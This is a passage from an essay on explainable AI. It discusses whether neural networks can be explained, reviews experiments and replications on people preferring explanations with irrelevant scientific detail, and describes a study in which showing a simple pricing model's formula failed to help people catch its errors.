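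Prasetya's conclusion that neural networks are not explainable in this sense is too strong. Part of the argument is that the mammogram network covers only one narrow subject, but this concerns how much the network can explain, while the dispute is about whether we can explain the network. The rest of the argument allows an exception for networks whose weights follow from a smaller set of principles. The small networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects come close to that, since a symmetrical arrangement of points accounts for much of what many of them do. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Andrés Páez also rejects the argument from the traditional accounts, saying that they do not apply to deep networks as they do to natural phenomena, and would rather aim for "understandable AI".

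### Irrelevant detail that sounds scientific

Even if an explanation has to work for a particular person, psychologists have found reasons not to rely on that person's judgment of whether it did. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people's sense of understanding often has little to do with whether an explanation is accurate. They also tend to prefer longer explanations and ones with more causes, so they may favor a trace simply because it is very long and contains a great many causes.

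In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether people prefer explanations that mention a more basic science, even when mentioning it explains nothing. One of their 24 examples was a male lizard that bobs its head when it sees another male. The good explanation was that the lizard treats the other male as a threat and is showing aggression. The bad one was, in effect, that males bob their heads because this is common in the mating season. Half the participants saw versions with an extra sentence about the hormones associated with aggression. Experts had confirmed that such additions contributed nothing to the explanations, and all versions were about equally long.

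The 259 participants were online workers and students. Each rated 12 explanations from −3 to 3:

| Explanations | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Without lower-level detail | 1.04 |
| With irrelevant lower-level detail | 1.26 |
| Bad | 0.53 |
| Good | 1.76 |

The irrelevant detail raised the average rating by 0.22, but good explanations scored 1.23 higher than bad ones, so people could mostly tell them apart. Among the online workers, the detail raised ratings of bad explanations (from 0.52 to 0.99) much more than ratings of good ones (from 1.71 to 1.80). The effect was clearest when the detail added brain science to psychology. Adding psychology to social science lowered the ratings.

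Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce the general finding in three online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. A student project also failed to reproduce a longer study that Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor published the same year, according to FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications. That failure is less informative because the students also did not find the clear difference between good and bad explanations that nearly everyone else finds.

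The narrower effect of brain science has held up better. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, collected ratings of explanations online from 430 people. People with little scientific training gave higher ratings when an explanation included an irrelevant sentence about brain scans, but the effect shrank as expertise increased. They also cite an analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their classroom exercise, however, 887 students rated the good explanation lower on average with the irrelevant sentence (0.28) than without it (0.83), on a scale from −2 to 2.

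It is therefore doubtful that people are generally attracted to lower-level detail. None of these experiments involved computers, so they can't show that people who favour the physical story do so because voltages sound scientific. A more dependable finding is that people overrate explanations that explain nothing. The bad explanations in the 2016 experiment were circular or irrelevant, yet their average rating was above zero, and Väth and colleagues found that even some neuroscientists gave such explanations two or three points out of three. So a customer may call a company's explanation satisfactory even if it explained nothing.

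### Seeing the whole model

A better test of an explanation is whether it helps people do something. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was simple enough for anyone to check its calculations by hand. One version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount. Another used eight facts about the apartment instead of two. Some participants saw the numbers in the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model.

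In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-factor model without seeing how it worked. On ordinary apartments, the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions, so following it more closely would have helped them.

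The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for a home that size. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, although seeing it might have been expected to help them notice the error. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

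Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and showing the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse if they had no warning, but there was no clear difference among those who were warned. This supports the distraction theory, although the researchers also think that people who had just worked out the model's high price may have kept their own estimates too close to it.

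These results count against the assumption that showing people more of a model's workings must help them. If two multiplications and a couple of additions can distract people from an obvious mistake, showing them 16 billion operations is unlikely to help them more. But the researchers tested only laypeople, not experts, using one model for one task. The participants also saw a general formula, which is more informative than a trace of a single prediction.

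The formula was useful to the researchers. They could see that it put a high price on every extra bathroom, whatever the apartment's size, and they used this to design examples it would get wrong. They wanted to find where the model would fail, and they knew what to look for in the numbers. The participants saw the same numbers but were trying to estimate a price.
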